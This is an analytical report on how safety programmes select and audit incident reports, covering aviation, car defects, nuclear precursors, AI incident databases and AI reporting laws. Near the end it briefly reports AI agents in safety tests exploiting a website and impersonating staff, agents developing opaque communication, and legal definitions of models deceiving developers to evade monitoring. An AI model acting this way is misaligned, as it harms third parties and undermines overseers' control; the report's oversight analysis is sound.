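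The FAA defines a near midair collision as an incident in which two aircraft could have collided because they came within 500 feet of each other, or in which a pilot reports a collision hazard. Radar data examined after the accident showed that aeroplanes came within 500 feet of helicopters on two of the routes near the airport an average of 5.6 times a month. It is hard to believe that none of the 874 cases met the definition. The reviewers did not normally look for voluntary reports, so they could miss a pilot's account of the encounter they were judging.

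The airline's data had a different weakness. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tells the crew to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously close, and PSA Airlines, which operated the flight, tracked these instructions. But during a descent the system does not give them below 900 feet, to avoid false alarms near the ground, and the collision happened at about 278 feet.

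By this measure, Reagan airport looked safer than average. Between February 2020 and February 2025, it had 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, and ranked 114th of 257 airports. An analyst who used this ranking to choose airports for closer study would have skipped Reagan. The ranking is misleading in much the same way as the comparison of the Cobalt with similar cars.

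The Army could have learned the most from the data but used very little of it. It did not collect safety data from its helicopters' flights or request the FAA's data. When a helicopter without a collision avoidance system sets off an airliner's alarm, its own crew may never find out. Another helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off these alarms. Radar data later showed that 260 of 523 flights along the section of the route where the collision happened had gone above the altitude limit at least once.

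Staff at the airport's control tower had used incident reports to identify places where aircraft came too close, including the place where the two aircraft later collided, and had proposed changes to the helicopter routes. The FAA's air traffic organisation resisted the changes. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that the working group's efforts were largely informal and that its proposals for the route were not adopted. Like the Babcock & Wilcox engineer before Three Mile Island, the tower staff understood the problem but could not make the change themselves.

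The NTSB studied Reagan National Airport because of the accident, so the records may look more alarming than they would have beforehand. The FAA had no standard definition of a dangerously close encounter, which makes it difficult to compare Reagan with other airports. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define these encounters and create a public database of them.

But the 75-foot gap could be calculated from the maximum altitude on the helicopter chart and the known angle of the runway's approach path, without hindsight or even incident reports. The FAA required its managers to review the chart every year, but the agency could not give the NTSB any record that they had done so.

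### Selecting reports by harm

Hospital safety reports cover events ranging from deaths to wrong doses that a nurse noticed before giving them. A hospital that cannot study every report might reasonably begin with deaths and severe injuries, because families need to know what happened and the rule is simple to apply. But the harm an error causes depends partly on luck. The same overdose might kill a frail patient and do no lasting damage to a stronger one.

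Suppose two drugs come in similar bottles and staff sometimes confuse them, with a one in 40 chance of severe harm each time. After ten such mistakes, there is a 78% chance that no patient has suffered severe harm. In that case, a hospital that reviewed only severe cases would have ten reports of the same hazard and would have reviewed none of them. It could also spend a lot of time on deaths that no change in care would have prevented.

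The complaints about GM's ignition switch show how much such a rule can miss. Of the 9,266 complaints about the recalled models, 72 mentioned an injury and three a death. One complaint from June 2005 said that the air bags in a 2005 Cobalt had not deployed in an accident that destroyed the car and injured someone, but it did not mention where the car was hit or whether it had left the road. In another complaint from that month, also about a 2005 Cobalt, a customer whose car had turned off three times while she was driving sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM. A service manager had also turned the car off by hitting her keychain with his knee. She blamed the ignition switch and warned that it could cause an accident or a death.

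A screener who selected reports by harm would have studied the first complaint and set aside the second. The second complaint involved no injuries, but it identified the cause almost nine years before the recall.

The IAEA's advice to consider what could have happened would help here, but it requires more knowledge than counting injuries does. A nurse can often say what a wrong dose might have done, but NHTSA's staff told the auditors that before the recall they had not understood how the switch defect affected safety. A hospital could test a harm-based rule by having clinicians reread some of the reports it had set aside. They would also need to compare reports with patients' records to find errors that nobody reported.

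### Selecting reports one at a time

Considering potential harm is not enough when each report is weak evidence. A car that stalls once might have any of a dozen faults, and a helicopter that passes 300 feet below an airliner might be there by agreement. The trooper's five complaints were convincing because they described the same thing happening to different drivers.

NHTSA's advanced screeners could have run the same search as the trooper. Some told the auditors that searching all the complaints took too much time. The inconsistent codes would have made the search harder, but the screeners could have avoided them by searching the text of the complaints for "knee" or "key".

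In 2010, one of NHTSA's screeners suggested reopening the 2007 proposal because of new complaints about the Cobalt's air bags. The air bag investigator updated his figures and found that the rate of complaints was falling, so the screener dropped the idea. A falling rate can be a good reason to wait if the complaints are about a worn part that owners are replacing, but not if several of them describe the same dangerous fault and nobody has repaired it.

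## How to divide limited review time and check the reports set aside

Nobody regularly checked the complaints that NHTSA's first screener set aside, so the agency did not know how many dangerous defects were among them. Studying every complaint in depth would have defeated the purpose of screening, but a programme can study a random sample of the reports it set aside to estimate how many important ones it missed. This leaves reviewers less time for reports that look serious, so the programme has to decide how to divide their time.

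### Estimating misses from a random sample

Suppose a programme set aside N reports. Reviewers draw n of them at random, study each in depth, and find that x are important. The estimate for the whole pile is:

missed reports ≈ N × x / n

If reviewers sample 300 reports from a pile of 10,000 and find three important ones, the estimate is 100 missed reports. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three reports, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 to 289. If the programme's ordinary reviews found 60 important reports in the same period, its recall is about 38%, but could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 74%.

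A sample with no important reports doesn't prove that the pile has none. If a share p of the pile is important, the chance that a sample of n reports contains none of them is about (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so 3/n is the usual 95% upper limit on p. If 300 reports are sampled and none are important, the limit is 1% of the pile, or about 100 missed reports in a pile of 10,000.

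Small samples leave much more room for misses. In 2024, INL set aside 141 licensee event reports. If analysts had studied 14 of them at random and found no precursors, there could still have been 25 precursors among the 141. The shortcut gives 30 because it ignores that the sample is a tenth of the reports set aside. The analysts found precursors in eight of the reports that INL passed on, so even after a clean sample of 14, recall could be anywhere from 24% to 100%. There are other reasons to doubt that INL missed 25 precursors, such as that other NRC staff see the same reports, but the sample would add little evidence.

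A fixed percentage is a poor way to set sample size. If reviewers find nothing in a 10% sample, the upper limit on missed reports is between 25 and 30 for almost any pile. The limit would have been about 26 for the 289 reports that the NRC says the first screening set aside in 2016, and it would be 28 for a pile of 10,000. Whether 28 misses are tolerable depends on how many important reports the programme finds and how dangerous the missed ones might be.

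To bring the limit for the 2024 pile down to five, analysts would have to study 55 of the 141 reports and find no precursors. The NRC estimates that a formal risk analysis takes from a few days to several months, but analysts could dismiss many of the 55 with a quick, pessimistic calculation, as they did with the leak at Perry. They could also combine samples from several years. If they studied 14 of 141 reports a year for five years and found no precursors, the limit would be 28 for the whole period, or fewer than six a year. Combining years works only if the screening stayed much the same throughout.

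### What a random sample can overlook

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every important report in the sample. If they recognise only three in four, the estimate of 100 misses should be about 133. The error can be much larger if reviewers share a mistaken belief with the screeners, such as the belief before the Three Mile Island accident that only large pipe breaks mattered. Including some reviewers from another department or profession would help.

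Random samples are also a poor way to find a single report that warns of disaster. If there is one such report among 10,000, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. An audit can show that a programme misses many important reports, but a good result cannot rule out that it missed one such report. This matters in nuclear power, where two precursors accounted for most of the risk that the NRC's programme identified over ten years.

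Reviewers can improve their chances by sampling more heavily where they expect misses. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 reports were hard to judge and the other 9,000 looked plainly minor, and reviewers sample 150 from each group:

| Group | Reports | Sampled | Important | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to judge | 1,000 | 150 | 6 | 40 |
| Plainly minor | 9,000 | 150 | 1 | 60 |

The reviewers find seven important reports, whereas a simple random sample of 300 might have contained three. Six of the seven are in the first group, the doubtful reports, but the one in the second group adds more to the estimate than those six combined. If the reviewers had audited only the doubtful reports, as many managers might prefer, they would have missed more than half of the estimated total.

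### The chance of noticing related reports

A Wisconsin state trooper connected a fatal crash to the Cobalt's ignition switch after finding five similar complaints. If reviewers see only one report of a fault like this, they may treat it as an isolated case. Suppose each report independently has a 5% chance of an in-depth review. The table shows how often reviewers would see at least one or at least two reports of the same fault.

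| Related reports | At least one reviewed | At least two reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |

If each of ten related reports has a 5% chance of being reviewed, the chance that reviewers see none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. They have a 32% chance of seeing exactly one and about a 9% chance of seeing two or more. When two are reviewed and eight analysts divide the reviews at random, the chance that the same analyst gets both is only one in eight.

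Reviewers can find more patterns with little extra effort by searching for similar reports whenever they study one. In the ten-report example, they would find the pattern up to 40% of the time instead of 9%, as long as the search works.

Grouping related reports before choosing which to review is better still. The screener can then judge ten drivers' reports of the same fault together. However, the size of a group has to count towards its priority. If the programme treated each group as a single item with the same 5% chance of review, reviewers would miss this fault entirely 95% of the time, which is worse than if the reports were left ungrouped. Once reviewers choose a group, they can study two or three of its reports in depth and read the rest quickly.

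Grouping matters even more when the screening criteria are wrong. In the calculation, each of the ten reports has an independent 5% chance, but if screeners consistently underrate a fault, the chance may be close to zero for all ten. A large group gives them a reason to question the rating. Screeners still need to recognise that the reports are related, and a text search can find some related reports that were filed under different trending codes. Many groups will concern harmless problems, because people also complain about common nuisances.

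### How the NRC checks its screening

The NRC used to check a sample of its screening decisions every year. According to the NRC's 2017 review, staff looked at at least 10% of the previous year's LERs to make sure INL had handled them correctly. The sample came from all the LERs, including those INL had passed on to analysts. For 2016, a 10% sample would have been about 35 reports, including about 29 that INL had set aside.

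The review does not describe this sample as random, so it may not have been an audit sample. The staff also asked a narrower question than whether INL had missed any precursors. Checking that INL applied the criteria correctly will not reveal whether the criteria leave out something dangerous. The 2019 leak at Brunswick met none of the criteria, but its estimated risk was just below the threshold for a precursor.

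In 2018, the NRC replaced the yearly sample with two checks that staff could do as part of their existing work: the programme manager's check at the clearinghouse meetings and the analysts' searches for overlapping faults. The manager could check far more than a tenth of the reports and could catch a mistake within weeks instead of the following year.

These checks found four errors in 2018, none involving a precursor. The NRC found two LERs that INL had wrongly set aside in 2019, one of which described a precursor, an automatic shutdown at Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama in which the plant lost offsite power. Analysts put the chance of core damage at 3 in a million. They identified only two precursors that year, so INL had initially set aside half of them. These numbers are too small to estimate INL's usual recall, but they show that the first screening can miss a precursor even when reviewers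 have written criteria and few reports to read.

One of the two mistakes happened because INL misread a report, and the other because it made a documentation error. A second reader could catch both kinds of mistake without doing a risk analysis.

The number of errors found fell from four to two, but that doesn't mean screening improved. The checkers may have been less attentive in 2019, or the mistakes harder to notice. With a random sample, reviewers know how many reports they studied and can scale up the result. The manager may have seen nearly every LER, but nobody knows what share of the errors a person would notice during a meeting about something else.

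Staff can roughly estimate the total number of errors from two overlapping checks if they record which errors each one finds. Suppose the meetings reveal three errors and the analysts' searches reveal two, with one error in common. If the checks are independent, the estimated total is 3 × 2 / 1 = 6 errors, of which two remain undiscovered. The NRC gives only a combined count for its two checks. The checks are also probably not independent, because a subtle error is hard to notice in both, so this method would tend to underestimate the total. In addition, analysts search only for reports from plants that already have a potential precursor.

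*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2021) still has a section on the screening check, but the main text of the reports for 2021 and 2024 gives no results from it. Hunter also revised the number of LERs set aside in 2019 from 183 to 164, because he counted only the latest version of each report and excluded cancelled ones. A programme that audits its screening needs to decide which reports to count before drawing a sample, although a 10% difference in the number set aside matters little when the sample is small.

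Another part of the NRC has had trouble with late discoveries. The agency reports "abnormal occurrences", events it considers significant for public health or safety, to Congress. One happened at an imaging company in Quincy, Massachusetts, in the 2024 fiscal year. According to the NRC, the contractor that runs its event database did not identify it as a possible abnormal occurrence until 28 January 2026, more than 15 months later. The staff now plan to check the database more often, which should shorten delays but will not help with events that the reviewers consistently misjudge.

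Software can also provide a second check on manual screening. Poore's *LER Screening Algorithm for Identification of Potential Accident Sequence Precursor Events* describes a program that searched coded LERs for failures and conditions common in precursors, so that people screening by hand would be less likely to overlook them. This is useful for catching familiar problems that a tired reader missed, but much less useful for finding new kinds of precursor, because the program looks for what past precursors had in common.

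The NRC could keep these checks and add a small random sample of the LERs that INL set aside. INL already has software that draws random records for a quality review of its coding, according to St. Germain, and could use it to draw this sample. An analyst could then estimate the risk of the sampled events without relying on the screening criteria.

### Four ways to choose reports

An audit measures how well a programme chooses reports, but the programme still needs a way to choose them. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, compared four ways in a simulation. They imagined an authority that receives reports about AI systems such as chatbots from three groups: ordinary users, participants in organised testing, and experts. They made these assumptions about the reports:

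| | Users | Organised testers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reports a month | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| Scale of potential damage | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Average accessibility | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Typical cost to process | 4.5 | 7.4 | 20 |

Accessibility measures how easily somebody could encounter or exploit the problem, from 0 to 1. (The averages and typical costs follow from the distributions in the paper.) The priority score combines accessibility, a, with potential damage, d:

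priority = log(1 + a × d)

For example, a problem with an accessibility of 0.7 and a potential damage of 100 scores 4.3. If the damage is 1,000, the score is 6.6. The logarithm does not change the order of reports ranked by score alone, but it matters when the authority also adjusts scores for variety. Here, a report with ten times the damage scores only about 1.5 times as high, so a modest bonus for an unusual type of risk can move a much less damaging report ahead of it.

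Each simulation covered 15 months. The authority spent the first three months measuring its workload, and then had the capacity to handle half the average monthly workload. It chose reports by order of arrival, at random, by priority, or by priority with a preference for varied types of risk. The researchers ran each policy 100 times.

| Policy | Mean damage per processed report | Mean cost per report | Damage per unit of cost |
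|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Priority | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority with variety | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Selecting reports by priority did about three times as well as order of arrival in damage per report, and adding variety reduced that result by 18%. But the reports with the highest priority cost more to process, so the authority could handle fewer. Per unit of cost, priority did 2.4 times as well as order of arrival, and variety reduced the result by only about 5%.

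Even that 5% difference may be due to chance. Order of arrival and random selection both ignore what a report describes, so the reports they select should have nearly the same average damage, but the two averages differed by 13%. A few reports of extreme damage can change these averages a lot. The simulation is good evidence that selecting by priority works better than selecting at random under its assumptions, but it does not show that selecting for variety meaningfully lowers the average damage of the reports chosen.

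The ranking also seems to have ignored how much work each report would take. Under the paper's formula, the authority would choose the set of reports with the highest total score that fits its capacity, which would favour reports that take less work. Yet the reports it processed by priority took more work than average. A programme with little time would do better to consider both the possible harm and the work required, while making sure that complicated hazards are not always passed over.

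### How far to trust the simulation

Cebrian and colleagues assumed that the problems experts report are, on average, at least ten times as damaging as those users report, so a policy that prioritises damage will favour experts. They also assumed that experts never report privacy problems or bias, and that users never report security problems. In reality, a user might be the first to notice a serious security fault, just as a trooper who worked for neither GM nor NHTSA explained the Cobalt crash.

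A more serious limitation is that the simulated authority knows every report's accessibility and potential damage before choosing. Real screeners have to guess them from a short account, and NHTSA's screeners thought that most complaints named the wrong part. Because the simulated authority never misjudges a report, the simulation tests prioritisation under the best possible conditions and can't estimate how many important reports a real programme would miss.

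The researchers also tried the method on 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content. They used software to score each conversation's toxicity, based potential damage on those scores, and estimated accessibility from the number of exchanges. Selecting by priority dealt with the high-scoring conversations first, which is expected because the same scores determined both the ranking and the damage. A proper test of the ranking would require people to judge independently which conversations were harmful.

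The 50% capacity is also far above the review rates in nuclear power and vehicle safety. On average, the simulated reports would take about 361 units of work a month. At 5% capacity, the authority would have 18 units a month, less than one typical expert report needs. It could process three or four user reports instead. Ranking by priority alone might exclude users almost completely, so there is a stronger case for reserving some time for other sources than at 50% capacity.

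Reviewing reports in order of arrival becomes unworkable when capacity is low. An authority that starts with no backlog and has time to review half of its reports would have a year's work waiting after 12 months. With time to review only 5%, it would have 19 years' work waiting. A report of a deadly defect that arrived at the end of the first year would then wait 19 years for review, and most of the people involved would have changed jobs by then.

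### Reporters who stop reporting

Choosing by priority can also affect which reports arrive later. In a second model by Cebrian and colleagues, each group's incentive to report rises when the authority processes more of its reports than the group expects, and falls when the authority processes fewer. Each type of risk becomes less common when the authority deals with reports about it and more common when it does not. In this model, the incentives of users and organised testers fell over time, while those of experts rose. Security problems became rarer, but problems with user experience and content moderation came back.

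These results mostly follow from the model's equations, so their value depends on whether reporters really behave this way. Some do, like the NHTSA screener who kept quiet about a faulty hood because earlier proposals about hood latches had led to nothing. But pilots send NASA more reports than ever, even though it fully processes only a small share. Filing can protect them from a penalty. Also, a reporter's incentive in the model never falls below half its original level, whereas a real reporter can give up altogether.

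If neglected reporters give up, a manager may mistake the drop in complaints about a hazard for an improvement and give the hazard even less attention. A short reply telling reporters what happened to their reports might prevent some of this, and it would take little time because it does not require an in-depth review.

### Dividing 500 reviews among 10,000 reports

Suppose a programme receives 10,000 reports a year and can review 500 of them in depth. It has already dealt with urgent hazards that need a warning the same day. A reasonable division of the remaining work would be:

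| Reviews | How to choose them |
|---|---|
| 300 | The highest priority, judged by potential harm and how likely it is |
| 50 | Ten groups of related reports, with five reports from each |
| 50 | The most serious reports from sources or hazard types that the first 350 reviews neglected |
| 100 | At random from the 9,600 reports that remain |

Staff can use their judgement to set the exact numbers, but they should group the reports first, so that a group's size can affect its priority, and draw the random sample last. Nobody should replace a dull report in the sample with a more interesting one, because that would bias the estimate. Reviewers should not know which reports come from the sample, or they may take less care with them.

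A random sample finds fewer important reports than the same number of high-priority reviews would. If 100 of the 10,000 reports are important, with 45 of them among the 300 highest priorities and eight among the next 200, a programme that used all 500 reviews on the highest priorities would find 53. The mixed programme would find 45 in its first 300 reviews, and its random sample would add about half a report on average. To do as well, it would have to find seven or eight important reports among the groups and neglected sources. It might find more if the pattern of complaints about the Cobalt is typical, but nobody can know this in advance.

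In return, the programme gets a rough estimate of how many important reports it misses. If the 100 sampled reports include no important ones, the upper limit is about 281 misses. If they include one, the estimate is 96, with a 95% interval from 2 to about 520. One year's sample can therefore reveal only a very bad failure. After three years, the programme would have 300 sampled reports, which would give a much more useful estimate if the screening rules had stayed the same. It could reduce the sample after several good years and increase it again whenever it changed its criteria or introduced new software.

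If staff did not read all 10,000 reports, they should sample the unread reports separately from those they read and set aside. For example, if they read 7,000 and chose 400 for review, they could draw 70 reports from the 6,600 set aside and 30 from the 3,000 unread. If a high share of the sampled unread reports prove important over several years, that would be a reason to hire more readers. A high share among those set aside would be a reason to change the criteria or train the screeners.

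The programme can also compare the random sample with the 50 lowest-ranked of its 300 priority reviews. If two of those 50 reports (4%) are important, compared with about 0.5% of the random sample over several years, the ranking still works well at that point, and a few more priority reviews might be worthwhile. If the two shares are about the same, the lower part of the ranking is no better than chance, and the programme should use that review time for something else until it has better criteria.

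## How AI incident databases and authorities select reports

Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect already published accounts, so journalists, courts and companies do much of the screening before an editor or a classifier sees anything. The databases have no access to internal reports like those at a nuclear plant, where workers write condition reports whether or not anyone outside the plant has noticed the problem.

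### How the AI Incident Database admits a case

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls wanting AI developers to have a shared record of past failures, as aviation and nuclear power already did. Anyone can submit a published account of an incident, and the editors also look for cases themselves.

The database calls each source document, such as a news article or court filing, a "report", and it calls the event an "incident". Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions for deciding whether to admit an incident:

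1. Is there a specific event?
2. Is an AI system identifiable?
3. Did the system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

An editor's third question is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. For example, if a company's ordinary access controls fail and expose data it collected to train a model, the event is outside the database's scope because no AI system caused the exposure.

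An incident can qualify even if the harm is small. An unjustified account suspension may qualify, but an hour-long chatbot outage does not. In November 2026, the AI Incident Database listed an incident in which an autonomous bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, without injuring anyone on board.

The editors are stricter about near misses. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, they count it as a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually don't, because a built-in safeguard worked. They also normally exclude errors that occur only in testing, as well as demonstrations of security flaws that nobody exploited. They can file some of these as "issues", meaning hazards that have not yet led to an event.

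Staff at a nuclear plant would want both robots reported, because the safeguard might fail next time. The stricter rule is understandable for a public database, since AI systems constantly make harmless mistakes and a small group of editors could not record them all. But it excludes much of what a plant's corrective action programme is meant to collect.

### Merging, volume and backlog

Several reports can describe one event. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the editors attach the regulator's notice to the existing incident. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) put the collection at more than 5,000 reports in January, when the newest incident number was 1361. That is nearly four reports per incident.

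If databases did not merge reports of the same incident, one famous case could be counted as dozens. Even after merging, incidents vary widely in scale. One is a $13,000 extortion scam against a single family. In another, Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. The number of incidents therefore cannot measure how much harm AI systems cause.

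The editors have been adding incidents faster. Atherton's quarterly roundups and the numbers on the database's front page give these totals:

| Period | Incident numbers | New incidents | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 49 |
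| August to mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 | 60 |

The first row comes from Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, and the second from Atherton's February 2026 roundup. The February to April figure is the difference between two roundups. The last row assumes that 1828 was the highest number in use.

Sixty a month is about three per working day, and each can take a lot of research. In a 2023 interview with the AI Incident Database, one editor said it was time-consuming to establish when a harm first occurred and who had developed the system. Thorough submissions reduce this work. McGregor describes the budget as tight.

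Submissions wait in a public queue, so outsiders can see some of the backlog. However, the roundups count only the incidents that editors add, so readers cannot use them to calculate the rejection rate or the number of good cases that editors rejected by mistake.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that some uncertainty about an incident's cause, severity and technical details is unavoidable. An editor working from a news story often cannot tell which model was involved, let alone why it failed.

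### The OECD's automatic filter

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses software instead of editors to find cases. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on a news service that scans 150,000 sources and collects more than a million stories a day, according to *The OECD AI Incidents Monitor*.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor filtered news in September 2025. The news service Event Registry grouped articles into events and tagged them by subject. The monitor retrieved events with tags such as "machine learning" or "self-driving car". A small language model, GPT-4o mini, read a summary of each event and removed those that seemed unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, then classified the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The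 monitor also put individual articles through the same two steps.

Screening events with a small, cheap model before a larger one saves money, but the larger model can correct only the small model's false alarms, because it never receives the incidents that the small model removed. Suppose 1,000 of the tagged events are real incidents. If the small model wrongly removes 10% of them and the larger model wrongly removes 5% of the rest, 855 are left. Someone who checked only those 855 would find that all of them were real and might think the filter was excellent. To estimate how many incidents were lost, in this case 145, someone would have to audit a sample of the events that each model removed.

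In September 2026, the OECD monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, with roughly ten times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database. Most of this difference probably comes from what the two collections accept. The monitor's list that month included a case of AI agents developing opaque communication in simulated environments, which Atherton and McGregor's rules would normally exclude because it stayed inside testing. The monitor also listed as a hazard an article about how people might misuse AI for espionage and disinformation, although no such event had happened.

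The classifier can also accept weak evidence. In one case, it classified an account as an incident because the account linked an AI system to job losses, even though the OECD monitor's automatic explanation included the caveat that the information was unverified and anonymous. An editor at the AI Incident Database can also accept an allegation, but has to judge whether the source is good enough.

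MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared how eight language models and expert reviewers classified reports from the AI Incident Database. This is a good way to test classification, but it cannot show how many incidents the database has missed, because every report in the test had already passed the editors' screening.

### News coverage as the first screen

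Either collection can include an event only after someone notices that an AI system was involved and someone publishes an account. An insurance company whose software wrongly rejects claims may never learn of the error, or may fix it without telling the public. If no account is published, neither an editor's judgement nor a better classifier can recover the case.

A search of Kosovo's local press gives some idea of how much this screen removes. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, had seen reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, so he searched local coverage, working backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country, since they partly reflect what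 Atherton chose to research.

In countries that nobody has searched in this way, local journalists have probably reported similar election videos that the database does not contain. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and reporting in English.

Public institutions also affect which incidents are easy to find. Nineteen of the 148 were errors in formal records such as court filings, policy documents and news articles. When lawyers cite invented cases, their opponents check the filings and judges describe the mistake in a public order. If a doctor follows a wrong suggestion from an AI system, the only record may be in a confidential patient file. The number of legal cases may therefore depend as much on how openly courts work as on how badly lawyers use AI.

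A user's own account is especially likely to go unrecorded. The editors prefer official documents, then independent reporting, then specialised or local sources with unique facts. They will rely on a firsthand social media post when it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. This is sensible protection against hoaxes, but when a chatbot does something strange in a private conversation, the user's post may be the only public evidence.

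Even cases reported in the press can take years to appear in the database. Incidents added in mid-2026 include a 2021 wrongful arrest in Maryland, in which police allegedly relied on facial recognition, and a 2023 stroke during sinus surgery, to which an AI-enabled navigation system allegedly contributed. A developer who searched the database in 2024 for failures of surgical navigation would not have found the surgical case.

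The overlap between the two collections could give a rough estimate of how many cases both miss, as with the NRC's two overlapping checks, but the estimate would be too low. Both collections depend heavily on the news, so they tend to include the same widely reported cases and miss the same unreported ones.

Trends in media coverage don't reliably show whether a harm is becoming more or less common. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts cases from the OECD's incident monitor into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. A theme's share can fall because the harm has become rarer or because journalists have become used to it. According to the monitor's website, incidents have also fallen as a share of all AI news, but the number of incidents could still have risen if other AI news grew faster.

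### Recorded but not investigated

When an editor admits an incident, they write a title and a description of about 500 characters, and they tag the developer, the user of the system, the harmed parties and the technology. This takes careful reading and coding but is not an in-depth review, because nobody tries to find out why the system failed or whether similar systems have the same fault. Atherton and McGregor say that the database does not establish whether each allegation is true.

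An investigation would require information the editors do not have, such as the system's logs, its instructions and the developer's pre-release tests. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, argue that independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from incidents and need support from industry and government to get it. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

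So a review rate for these databases would not mean much. They select published accounts well enough to show what kinds of harm occur, and researchers have used the databases to develop categories of harm, but someone with access to the system still has to find the cause of an incident.

### What companies must report by law

Unlike incident databases, authorities can demand information. According to the updated version of Wei and Heim (2026), only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI in November 2025. China requires companies to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. New York has since finalised its own law, the RAISE Act.

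The European and American rules differ in whom they cover and how quickly companies must report:

| Rule | What companies report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | National authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
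| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving models that pose systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious security breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
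| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | The state, which is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

"High-risk" systems include AI used for decisions about jobs, credit or public benefits. Frontier models are those trained with a very large amount of computing power. The code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to meet their duty under the AI Act to report serious incidents involving the most capable models.

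Only some of these duties are in force. The EU's duty for the most capable models has applied since August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so authorities will probably receive few reports under it before those duties apply.

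The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. A bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as "hazard", "failure" and "safety incident" and create a path towards federal reporting. McGregor describes its starting points as voluntary and expects the definitions and thresholds to be politically difficult.

### High thresholds

California's definition of a critical safety incident shows how few events a law may cover. It has four parts:

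- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

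Few if any of the 148 incidents that Atherton describes would clearly meet this definition. Even the allegation that ChatGPT helped someone plan a mass shooting at Florida State University would be hard to fit within it.

In October 2026, during safety tests that the company Trajectory Labs was running on publicly available frontier models, AI agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. An engineer would want to know about this, and a nuclear plant would obviously file a condition report on a comparable escape from a test. But SB 53 probably would not have required a report, because nobody was injured and the agents do not seem to have deceived the companies that developed them. The public knows about the case because Epoch AI published its own account.

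The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes a death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One of these outcomes must still have occurred, so the definition leaves out most near misses.

Near misses make up most reports in other fields. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A rule that covered only major harm would have excluded more than 99% of those reports before anyone screened them.

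Lawmakers have reasons for setting a high reporting threshold. A small new office that received thousands of reports about wrong answers from chatbots might end up like NHTSA, where one employee spent less than a minute on each complaint. Wei and Heim also warn that product complaints can overwhelm a reporting system. The high threshold keeps the number of reports low enough to read, but the office misses the early warnings that programmes such as NASA's are designed to collect.

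Companies may also interpret a threshold narrowly. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their reporting laws. According to research that Wei and Heim discuss, companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves also took the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

### How authorities must handle the reports

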